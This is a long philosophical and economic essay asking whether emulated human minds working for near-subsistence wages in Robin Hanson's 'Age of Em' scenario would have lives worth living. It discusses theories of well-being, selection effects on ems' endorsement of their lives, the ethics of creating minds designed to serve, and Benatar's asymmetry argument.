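# Would lives in a world of emulated minds be worth living?

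## Emulated workers and why their wages would fall to subsistence

An em, short for "emulation", is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain that behaves much as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) asks what society would look like if ems existed and could do most jobs. He expects billions and perhaps trillions of ems, most of them working hard for pay that barely covers the cost of running them, yet he concludes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". Critics who accept much of his forecast reject that conclusion, disputing whether such lives would be good on balance for the ems living them. Judging this requires some idea of what the lives would contain and why ems would be so poor.

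An em reproduces the internal causes of a person's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs in this way, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, and "simulation" for one that matches them by any means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may catch the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

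Hanson's economic argument requires only that ems behave like humans, since employers pay for work. Whether their lives are worth living also depends on whether ems are conscious, because a life can be good or bad only for a being that has experiences. Hanson describes ems in the language we ordinarily use for people, and in a June 2016 exchange on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accused him of assuming that ems are conscious while claiming to take no side. Hanson replied that he was making no philosophical claim and that any other language would have made the book unreadable.

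A human brain emulation is likely a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit fly brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites an estimate that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading.

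The debate about such lives predates this research. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that wages would fall and that workers who value life even when it is hard would become more common ("upload" was then the usual word for an em). In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the economics but drew a much darker picture from it, warning of a world of conscious workers and endless drudgery. Hanson and Caplan argued over the forecast in blog posts, and Caplan stressed on Econlib that biological humans could live well off their capital while the machines earned only enough to cover their upkeep. Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and an online reading group discussed the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 18*. Hanson's *The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, with an enlarged paperback in 2018. He was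 still presenting the scenario at the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend* in Puerto Rico on 6–8 February 2026, in a talk also titled *The Age of EM*.

### Life in Hanson's baseline scenario

Hanson calls his picture a baseline, meaning what he thinks is likely in competitive markets with little regulation if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He assumes that engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds but can make only limited tweaks to their design, and that other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. A *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor called the assumed difficulty of building human-level intelligence from scratch one of the scenario's weakest parts, and progress in AI since 2016 has made that assumption harder to defend. If it is wrong, the em economy may be brief or may never come.

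Most ems in the baseline scenario work and play in virtual reality. Their surroundings are beautiful and comfortable, with no intense hunger, illness or pain, and nobody needs to eat or clean. Physically, they run in a few hot, dense cities where racks of computers and cooling pipes fill about equal volumes. To stay in existence, an em must earn enough to pay for its hardware, energy, cooling and space. A subsistence wage just covers these costs. To earn it, ems work hard for half or more of their waking hours. Hanson suggests perhaps 12 hours in a subjective day, meaning a day as the em experiences it.

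Because employers could copy one excellent worker a million times, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand humans, people as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. The copies of one human form a clan. Clan members share a past up to the moment of copying, and they trust one another more than family members do. Most ems are subjectively 50 or older, near the age when their productivity peaks. After about a subjective century of work, their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire to run at a much slower speed.

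An em can run faster by renting more hardware. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so a day of experience costs about the same at any speed in this range. He estimates that the typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an em experiences a day in about a minute and a half, and a thousand years in a calendar year.

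Spurs do much of the work. They are copies made for a task of a few hours and then ended or retired to a much slower speed. A spur needs no hardware time for time off. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but loses whatever the copies learned on the job. How to count the ending of a spur is a hard question, though Hanson expects ems to see it as choosing not to remember an afternoon.

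The em economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it. With monthly doublings, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Caplan, writing on Econlib, thought this absurd. He argued that zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would each slow such growth, and that each doubling would run into new obstacles. He called odds of one in a million generous, even supposing that ems exist. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Caplan's doubts are reasonable, but slower growth would not keep wages from falling, because it makes it easier for the number of workers to grow faster than output.

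### How copying drives pay down to running cost

In an ordinary labour market, high pay draws in new workers slowly, because they have to be born, grow up and train. Bostrom attributes today's high incomes to this lag and to people's limited desire for children, which together have let the world economy grow faster than the population for a long time. Ems have no such lag, because a copy is a trained adult from its first moment. An em population could double in days or less if hardware were available.

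Hanson's 1994 essay describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she asks only whether the copy would consider its life worth living, and decides that it would if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She agrees, and keeps agreeing to further copies until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Even if most other lawyers refuse such terms, this changes little, because the few who accept can fill the whole market. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of lawyers are now copies of her.

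An invented example illustrates the stopping point. Running one em lawyer for a subjective day costs 1.00, the first thousand copies earn 5.00 a day each, and pay halves whenever the number of copies quadruples.

| Copies | Daily wage | Surplus per copy | Surplus of all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 6,000 |
| 6,250 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6,250 |
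| 9,000 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 6,000 |
| 16,000 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 25,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

At a wage of 5.00, a new copy earns 4.00 a day more than it costs, and whoever finances it can share in the gain. At 2.50 the gain is 1.50, which is still a reason to make another. The gain reaches zero only when the wage falls to 1.00, with 25,000 copies at work. Stronger or weaker demand for lawyers would raise or lower the final number of copies, but the wage would still fall to 1.00.

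Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the usual economic argument for why wages could fall even though ems are customers as well as workers. Production also depends on things that investment cannot quickly expand, such as land, so each worker has less of them to work with as the number of workers grows. Bostrom similarly argues that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light could not gather resources exponentially, whereas unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially.

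Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on the 2016 exchange, wondered who would want so many ems. He noted that people have children partly as a result of sex, but ems do not make copies as a by-product of anything they enjoy. In Hanson's account, nobody has to want a large population. It can arise because lenders want a return, firms want cheap lawyers, and ems with no strong feelings about copies agree to be copied.

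A better objection is that few people would accept the wages at the bottom of the table. Hanson conceded in 1994 that most people who would make productive uploads today would refuse to work at subsistence level. Wages could therefore stop falling at a floor set by workers' values. This would be above the subsistence floor, below which workers become too unproductive to cover even their reduced costs. But he expected the first floor to fall towards the second, because copying multiplies whoever accepts the lowest pay, copies inherit their originals' values almost perfectly, and lenders would look for capable people with unusual preferences. Such people might accept the work without enjoying it.

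Talented workers would lose most of the wage premium they earn today, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage from the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since em lawyers would cost no more than em janitors.

Ems are poor in the sense that their pay barely exceeds their running cost, which already includes comfortable surroundings. The *Book review* suggested that one could just as plausibly describe ems as rich people with high living expenses. If computers become cheaper, an em's running cost falls, and competition then lowers its wage too.

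### What could hold wages up

Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. If either assumption is false, wages can stay above subsistence.

A government could keep the wage in the example at 2.00 by capping the number of copies at 6,250, but the cap would be hard to enforce. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong international agreements some country would go ahead anyway, and that covert copying might continue even under a world government. In the book he adds that an effective limit would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A legal minimum wage has a further drawback, which Hanson raised in a blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. If the law holds pay at 2.00 while an em costs 1.00 to run, anyone who can enslave an em keeps the difference. At subsistence wages, a slave-owner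 gains almost nothing. He compares this to Russian serfdom, where a shortage of labour gave landowners a reason to bind peasants to the land.

Hanson thought in 1994 that politicians under pressure to act should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and compensate those who would otherwise lose out. Such a tax would reduce the number of ems without making any of them better off. In the example, with a tax of 0.50 a day on each copy, copying stops when the wage falls to 1.50, at about 11,000 copies, and each still keeps 1.00 after tax. A welfare programme could not make them better off either if copying remained unrestricted. Bostrom argues that a programme guaranteeing every upload an income would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew.

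Clans might keep wages above subsistence by limiting how many copies they make. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families of copies could centralise decisions about copying in order to control prices, and in the book clans negotiate over labour as a unit. The last column of the table shows that the copies' combined surplus is largest when there are 6,250 of them, at a wage of 2.00, so a clan with no rivals would stop there. If there are rivals, each clan profits by adding copies while the others hold back. In the textbook model of this (Cournot competition, in which each competitor chooses its own quantity and takes the others' as given), two equal clans bring the example wage down to 1.33, five bring it to 1.11 and fifty to 1.01. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages, although far fewer might compete in any one trade. A clan would also have trouble holding its own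 copies to a higher wage, because a copy that faces deletion for lack of work has a strong reason to accept 1.01.

Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at its highest level, could prevent the outcome. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed a milder solution, which would treat each lineage of copies as a single legal unit with a fixed vote and a basic income. The lineage could divide its share among as many members as it liked, but a yearly quota would limit splits into new units. Another participant replied that any system becomes feasible once someone has the power to enforce it, and that this leads back to the singleton. The reply looks right about a permanent solution, but a weaker regime could still delay the fall in wages. That delay would matter a great deal to a typical em, who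 would experience one calendar month as more than eighty years.

### How far above subsistence

Hanson usually says that em wages would be "near" subsistence, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he said that they would "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". The *Book review* asked whether that meant 1 per cent above subsistence or 50 per cent, a difference it considered important, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50. Someone who was evidently Hanson replied beneath the review that he should have been clearer, and guessed that 10 per cent would be typical, with variation between individuals.

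He offered the figure as a guess. In the example market, five or six equal clans would produce a margin of 10 per cent, while a margin of 50 per cent would require fewer than two. The model is crude, but it suggests that a margin as large as 50 per cent would depend on clans colluding or on something else that restricts copying.

Suppose an em, a long-lived copy, is awake for 16 hours of each subjective day, spends 10 of them at work and 6 at leisure, and earns the same amount in each working hour. These hours are illustrative, but they fit Hanson's "half or more" and are a little gentler than his 12. If pay is 1 per cent above subsistence, the worker covers the day's running cost in 9 hours and 54 minutes, which leaves about six minutes' pay. A margin of 10 per cent leaves about 55 minutes' pay. At 50 per cent, the worker covers the cost in 6 hours and 40 minutes, and could then stop and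 have more than nine hours of leisure, or keep working and save for retirement.

*The Age of Em* also says that once a thousand humans have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities, which seems to imply a much larger margin. Part of the gap may come from the hours in which an em earns nothing. If the example worker rents hardware for all 24 hours of the day and is paid for 10, each hour's pay must cover 2.4 hours of running costs. Training and retirement push the multiple higher. A spur avoids most of these costs, which is why Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. At any given moment, most ems would therefore only remember leisure like the example worker's six hours, rather than have it themselves.

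## Choosing a test for a life worth living

Suppose an em works for 10 hours and rests for 6 in each subjective day, and we score each waking hour from −10, for the worst an hour can feel, to +10, for the best. Zero is an hour that is neither good nor bad to live through, though where that point lies is disputed. If work is mildly unpleasant, at −2 an hour, leisure is pleasant, at +3, and sleep counts for nothing, the day comes to 10 × (−2) + 6 × 3 = −2. These hours and scores are invented, but they show that a worker's feelings could add up to a slightly bad day even if the worker chose, whenever asked, to go on living.

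The total is close enough to zero that small changes could reverse its sign. Swapping an hour of work for an hour of leisure adds 5 points, so working 24 minutes less a day would bring the total to zero. The total would also be zero if work felt like −1.8 instead of −2. A worker paid 10 per cent above subsistence could swap enough work for leisure to end the day at about +2.5, but one paid only 1 per cent above it would still be at −1.5.

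### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists identify well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and duration, as the sum above does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts contentment, relief and satisfaction as pleasures, and boredom and unease as displeasures, so an hour at −2 could be dull with a little pride in it, rather than painful. For a hedonist of Bentham's kind, the worker's life is slightly bad for the worker, regardless of what the worker wants. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, so on his view an evening of good conversation might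 make up for more dull work than its intensity suggests. Critics have long replied that Mill was no longer valuing pleasure alone. A better-known objection to hedonism, the experience machine, applies mainly to minds built only for pleasure.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The example worker wants to go on and does, so it seems to be doing well. But the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a drug, free and always available, that causes a very strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, and going without it causes severe suffering. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires counts each dose in the addict's favor, yet nobody has a good reason to start taking the drug. An em that woke each morning with a craving to work, and got nothing from the work except the end of the craving, would be in the same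 position.

One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Someone who would prefer not to be an addict then has a reason to refuse the drug. This helps less with a dedicated worker, who may on reflection want to live that way. It also counts the desires of people who cannot picture the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised as a monk who could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Ems have an advantage over the monk because each remembers the life of the human it came from. If the theory counts only informed desires, it must still deal with John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Anyone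 who does should probably accept the same of an em that knows what else is possible and wants to draft contracts for a century.

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even apart from pleasure and desire. The example worker might have old friends, great skill and a long record of finishing difficult projects, as Hanson expects of most ems, so a list theorist could call its life good even at −2 a day. Some lists also include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. A worker who lacked it might have a poor life even at +2. Critics usually call such theories elitist because they imply that things can benefit people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting friendship or knowledge only when the person also enjoys or desires it. A more practical problem for judging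 ems is that list theorists have no agreed rate at which a friendship offsets an hour at −2, so two of them with the same facts can reach opposite verdicts.

### From theories to tests

People who argue about ems ask whether the life holds more pleasure than displeasure, whether the em wants to continue, whether it is glad to have existed, or whether an informed outsider would create such a life. They rarely start from a theory of well-being.

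Wanting to continue is the easiest of these to observe, but people can want to live when they have little left to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying person who fights to stay alive though she knows she has much pain and little or no pleasure ahead. Hedonists can answer that she secretly expects some pleasure. That may be true of some people, but there is no reason to believe it of everyone who clings to life.

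A life can also be worth continuing without having been worth starting. Suppose an em spends ten subjective years in harsh training at −4 a day, followed by twenty years of work at +1 a day. When the training ends, the em has good reason to go on, because everything ahead is good. Over the whole life, though, the bad outweighs the good by two to one. Plans, attachments and a fear of death also give people reasons to continue living that they did not have before they existed. The philosopher David Benatar goes much further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm, though he allows that many lives are worth continuing once begun.

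Copying blurs the distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. A new em copy wakes with perhaps fifty years of memories, a circle of friends and a half-finished plan for the week, so it already has reasons to go on living that a newborn child lacks. If someone asks it whether making the copy was a good idea, it will answer as a person who already has those reasons.

Being glad to have existed comes closer to a judgement on the whole life than wanting to go on living does, since a person might want to live until tomorrow out of fear and still wish never to have been born. But gladness depends on what the person remembers and how they interpret it, and they may remember one good evening better than ten dull hours.

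Asking the outsider's question keeps the fear of death and errors of memory from distorting the answer. The outsider must know what every hour of the em's life feels like and care about the em for its own sake, since an outsider who wanted cheap legal work would create almost any em, however its life went. The philosopher Stephen Darwall has proposed that a person's welfare is what one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. But the outsider must still decide what to want for the em, and so must still choose among hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

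| Test | Verdict on the example worker | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasure than displeasure | Narrowly not worth living | A total of −2 a day |
| Wants to continue | Worth living | Its wish to go on |
| Glad to have existed | Probably worth living | Its memories and its view of its past |
| Informed outsider would create it | Depends on the outsider | No if only feelings count, perhaps yes if friendship and achievement also count |

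### How much an em's endorsement shows

Hanson relies mostly on what ems would think. In *The Age of Em*, he points out that most ems are made for a purpose and remember agreeing to it beforehand, so they are more grateful to exist than we are and accept their place in the world more readily. Most also remember plenty of recent leisure and a long history of succeeding against the odds. This is an endorsement test, under which a life is worth living if the one who lives it is glad to exist or wants to go on.

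The main objection to using ems' endorsement of their lives as the test is based on Hanson's own economics. If the minds copied most are those that value life even when it is hard, ems will endorse their lives whether or not the lives feel good. Their satisfaction would be like that of a club's members after everyone dissatisfied has left.

This matters because it may be possible to want a life without enjoying it. Wanting and liking can occur separately in the brain, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan have shown in experiments since the 1980s. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward circuits, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they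 still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no greater liking for it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain addiction similarly, arguing that repeated drug use strengthens the craving while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

These experiments make it credible that a human-like mind could be driven to work it did not enjoy, but they do not show that ems would be like this. The wanting in the experiments is an urge triggered by cues, which Berridge distinguishes from a considered wish about one's future. An em that looks back over a subjective century and is glad of it shows more than that kind of urge. But an employer who wants tireless workers has no reason to care which kind of wanting keeps them working.

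Among people in general, wanting to live is imperfect evidence of a good life, but it is still some evidence. Whether the same holds for ems depends on how often those with bad lives would say they want to live, and on who gets copied. Suppose an employer can choose among 1,000 capable people, 500 of whom would have good lives as ems and 500 bad ones. In the first group, 90 per cent would agree to be copied. In the second, 20 per cent would agree anyway, out of ambition, duty or fear of death. The employer makes the same number of copies of each person who agrees. The table shows this case and two harsher ones, all with invented figures.

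| Case | Would have good lives | Agree, good life | Agree, bad life | Share of copies with good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild conditions | 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Harsh conditions | 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Harsh conditions, and those with bad lives agree just as often | 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the mild case, choosing only willing people raises the share of good lives from 50 to 82 per cent, so willingness is still some evidence of a good life after selection. All of that evidence comes from the original choice to accept or refuse. Asking the copies afterwards whether they are glad to exist adds nothing, because in this example they all say yes. In the harsh case, the same rates of agreement leave two-thirds of the copies with bad lives, because many more of the candidates would have bad ones. In the last case, willingness has no connection with how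 life feels, so the copies are no better off on average than the people the employer started with.

If one clan supplied all the workers in a trade, they might all have good lives, or none might. The percentages would then give the chance that all the workers have good lives, instead of the share who do.

Which case the em economy resembles depends partly on how hard employers must search for willing workers. Hanson has argued that if a large fraction of ordinary people would agree to copies on low wages, employers could find enough workers without selecting much for strange preferences. The em economy would then be more likely to resemble the first two cases than the third. This argument is hard to reconcile with his 1994 concession that most productive candidates would refuse subsistence wages. If they did refuse, employers would have to draw on an unusual minority, who might accept because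 they especially enjoy work or because they care little whether they enjoy it.

Whether ems want more copies of themselves, or want to run faster, is poor evidence that their lives are worth living, because copying multiplies the ems that want to be copied. An em population might keep growing at any level of misery so long as some members wanted it to grow. Better evidence would come from questions whose answers selection has not shaped, such as how an hour of work feels while it is passing. Even these answers could be skewed if employers prefer workers who do not complain. Hanson expects ems to let trusted team-mates read the surface of their minds while using software to hide their feelings from outsiders, so outsiders might not be able to see the best evidence.

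It makes sense to judge em lives first by how ems feel from hour to hour, taking pleasure and displeasure broadly, and to treat their endorsement of their lives as evidence about those feelings. If we started with endorsement instead, we would reach a favourable verdict on almost any em population that competition produced, including a wretched one. Starting with feelings does not require believing that hedonism is true. Someone who thinks that a considered wish to live matters in itself can add that afterwards.

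### Preferences that adapt to poor conditions

Social scientists had already studied a similar problem in humans. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster examined people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they cannot have. He called such preferences adaptive. He distinguished them from the deliberate effort to want less that the Stoics recommended, because the fox neither chooses nor notices his change of mind.

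The economist Amartya Sen thought that measures of welfare based on satisfaction overlook deprived people, because such people often adjust their hopes and complaints to what seems possible. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. She concluded that a society should judge how people live by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, instead of by whether they are content.

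Ems in a competitive economy need not change their preferences as the fox does with the grapes, because selection can fill the economy with ems that never wanted what they lack. One way to detect adaptive preferences is to widen people's options and see whether their wishes change. An em that had always loved work might easily pass this test. It might return to its desk within a week of being offered a year of paid leisure, but that would not show whether it enjoyed being there. Sen's survey is a closer parallel because it shows how far people's reports of their condition can differ from their actual condition.

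### Workers made content to serve

A separate dispute concerns beings designed to enjoy serving. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, gives the best-known defence of making them. According to an article from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he argues that robots could be persons in the full moral sense, that their makers could design them to do our ironing and similar chores, and that this would not wrong them. He compares them to human employees, arguing that if a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, a designed person could reasonably make the same choice.

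Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers the version of the case most favourable to Petersen. His imagined AI servants enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, could leave whenever they liked and have wanted to serve since they began to exist. He argues that making them would still impair their autonomy. One reason is that all their desires derive from someone else's. They want to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. The other is that their makers gave them these desires in order to use them. He calls autonomy a central good of a life well lived, so on his view part of the harm is to the servants' own well-being, however happy they are.

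Hanson's ems are mostly unlike these servants. They have friends and lovers, work for pay and want many things that no employer wants. Bales accepts that an AI can be made to serve humans to some extent without impairing its autonomy, if it also has a broad range of other desires that it can revise. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts the servants with a real person, Cam, a custodian in his sixties at Schwitzgebel's university. Cam has cleaned the student cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s, and spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither Cam nor a robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons lacks self-respect. But such a worker would quit if conditions became bad enough. If an em on subsistence wages quits, it may be able to afford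 only a very slow retirement. This weakens the comparison with Cam more than the em's love of work does.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that some slaves were happy. The owners profited from this claim, and em employers would profit from similar claims about their workers. Hanson has objected to comparing poor ems with slaves, arguing that most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves do. His objection is fair if ems can refuse work and choose their employers, but not if someone owns them.

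Much of this dispute is about whether creating such beings is right, which is a different question from whether their lives are good for them. Bales discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. He thinks this is wrong even if the child is better off as a slave than not existing. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine, to save money for other things. The child might well prefer that life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. He concedes that a classical utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and suffering they produce, would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants, and says that he and the utilitarian will have to disagree.

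Pruss (2026) goes further in a blog post, arguing that people make artifacts to serve their purposes, so making a digital person treats that person as a mere means, even if the maker's only purpose is for the person to live freely. If he is right, it would be wrong to create an em with a fortune and no work to do, just as it would be wrong to create an em who works as an exhausted lawyer. His argument therefore cannot help to decide which of them has a life worth living.

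### Selecting the willing and altering the unwilling

Many people who dislike engineering contented workers would not object to hiring someone who already loves the job. A story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Bales retells, supports this reaction. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth so that her psychology matches Ann's in every relevant respect. The two now want the same things, but only Ann seems to govern her own life. Copying a willing em would be like hiring more Anns, while editing a reluctant em to make it willing would be like hypnotising Beth.

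The difference matters to whether someone has been wronged, because the dean overrode Beth's own aims. But if Ann and Beth really are alike, an afternoon in the library feels the same to both, and a hedonist would rate it equally good for each. A desire theorist who considers only present wishes would agree. Someone who counts autonomy among the goods of life could still say that Beth's life is worse than Ann's.

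Selection can also resemble alteration. Hanson's baseline allows small tweaks to em minds. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 copies of a reluctant lawyer, gives each a different random tweak, keeps the one most eager to do the work and deletes the rest. The firm didn't choose the winner's new desires in advance, but it arranged for some such desires to appear and then multiplied them because they were profitable. On Bales's account, it counts against the procedure that the worker has its desires because they serve its maker, just as it would if an engineer had written them in. Copying a person who grew up loving the law is different, because an ordinary human life produced the love and the firm's interest explains only why there are so many copies.

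A worker's eagerness is also better evidence of enjoyment if the firm selected for it than if the firm installed it with a tweak. In people today, wanting to do a job and enjoying it usually go together, so a firm that picks willing people will tend to get some who enjoy the work. A tweak aimed only at willingness could increase wanting without changing liking, as the mutation did in Berridge's mice. So if the example worker grew up eager to work, its eagerness is some reason to suspect that −2 is too low a score for its working hours, but it is no reason if a firm installed the eagerness.

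## Setting the zero point, and whether typical human lives fall below it

An em begins with the memories, tastes and moods of a particular human, so whether em lives are worth living depends partly on whether human lives are. If ordinary human lives are bad on balance, a copy that works longer hours than its original would have to feel better than the original does for its life to be worth living. If ordinary lives are comfortably good, an em could lose a lot of leisure and still have a good life.

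The zero point is the level at which an hour or a life is neither good nor bad. Moving it can change whether an em's life counts as good or bad, even if the em feels the same. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the example worker finds 10 hours of work slightly pleasant, at +0.5 an hour instead of −2, and still enjoys 6 hours of leisure at +3 an hour. The day totals 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 3 = +23. But if people set zero too low by 2 points, only a tenth of the scale, then an hour they would score at +2 is really neutral. Each of the 16 waking hours loses 2 points, and the day totals 23 − 32 = −9. Setting zero too low by more than about 1.4 points would make the day bad.

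A human with the same feelings who worked eight hours a day, five days a week, would average about +34 a day before the correction and about +2 after it. So if the error is between about 1.4 and 2.1 points, the human's life is good and the em's is bad. Outside that range, both lives are good or both are bad.

### Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar gives two arguments for his view that coming into existence is always a harm. One of them requires no estimate of how people feel:

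1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives someone who exists.
5. From 1 and 3, never existing is better than existing as far as a person's pains are concerned.
6. From 2 and 4, existing is no better than never existing as far as the person's pleasures are concerned.
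7. Every life contains some pain, so it would have been better for every person never to have existed.

Benatar defends premises 3 and 4 by pointing to common judgements that they would explain. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will live in agony, but few think they have a duty to create a happy child for that child's sake. We feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

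David Benatar accepts that a life of perfect bliss, apart from one pinprick, would be worse than no life at all. On his view, an emulated mind's wages, hours and surroundings would affect how badly its creation harmed it, but not whether it did.

Critics reply that the two premises rely on different standards. If nobody exists, it is unclear for whom the absence of pain is good. Benatar answers that we judge it by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so by the same standard the absence of pleasure is bad. If we consider only people who exist, neither absence is good or bad. Applying either standard to both pain and pleasure brings back the ordinary comparison, in which enough pleasure can outweigh a life's pains.

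Step 6 is also doubtful. If pleasure is good and its absence is neither good nor bad, having the pleasure seems better than not having it. The philosopher Ben Bradley has argued that denying this is incoherent. Benatar supports the step by comparing two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill and lacks the capacity to recover quickly. That capacity is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. The analogy is weak because quick recovery is useful only to someone who gets ill, whereas pleasure is worth having for its own sake.

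The common judgements may also be explained by a strong duty not to cause misery and little or no duty to create happiness. That would explain why nobody is obliged to have happy children, even if happiness would benefit those children. The asymmetry therefore has much less support than Benatar claims, and anyone who rejects it has to ask how much good and how much bad a life contains.

### Whether people overrate their lives

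Benatar's other argument is about those amounts:

1. People recall good events more easily than bad ones, and they expect the future to go better than it does.
2. They adapt to lasting hardship, so it gradually stops lowering their ratings of their lives.
3. They judge their lives by comparison with other people's, and so overlook troubles that everyone shares.
4. Their reports that their lives are good are therefore unreliable, and usually too favourable.
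5. Lives contain far more bad than these reports suggest, whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or the goods on an objective list.
6. So even the best lives are much worse than people think, and no life is worth starting.

In support of premise 5, Benatar lists discomforts that take up much of an ordinary day but that people hardly count, such as hunger, thirst, tiredness, a full bladder, and being too hot or too cold. People also spend much of their lives wanting things they do not yet have, and soon after getting them want something else.

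The biases in the first three premises are real, but they show only that people's ratings are too high, not by how much. If the example worker overrated each hour by 1 point, its day would still total +7. Benatar therefore relies on premise 5 to show that lives are bad and not merely less good than people say. His critics can answer that most of the discomforts on his list are mild and brief, and that some add to the pleasure of relieving them. For example, ten minutes of thirst is a minor discomfort compared with the enjoyment of the drink that follows.

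Adaptation is also weaker evidence for Benatar than it looks. Suppose someone loses the use of her legs and is in good spirits again three years later. A hedonist should say that her days have improved, not that she now misjudges them. Her rating of her life is misleading only if she still feels bad much of the time and has stopped noticing. Comparison with others is weaker evidence for the same reason, since it can make people feel better as well as say that they do.

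Ems would escape many of the discomforts on Benatar's list in their comfortable virtual surroundings, so on this point his reasoning supports a virtual life over a biological one. But they would still get tired, bored and frustrated, and probably more so than most humans if they worked 10 or 12 hours a day. They would also find this hard to notice, because they would have had decades to get used to such days and everyone around them would be working just as hard.

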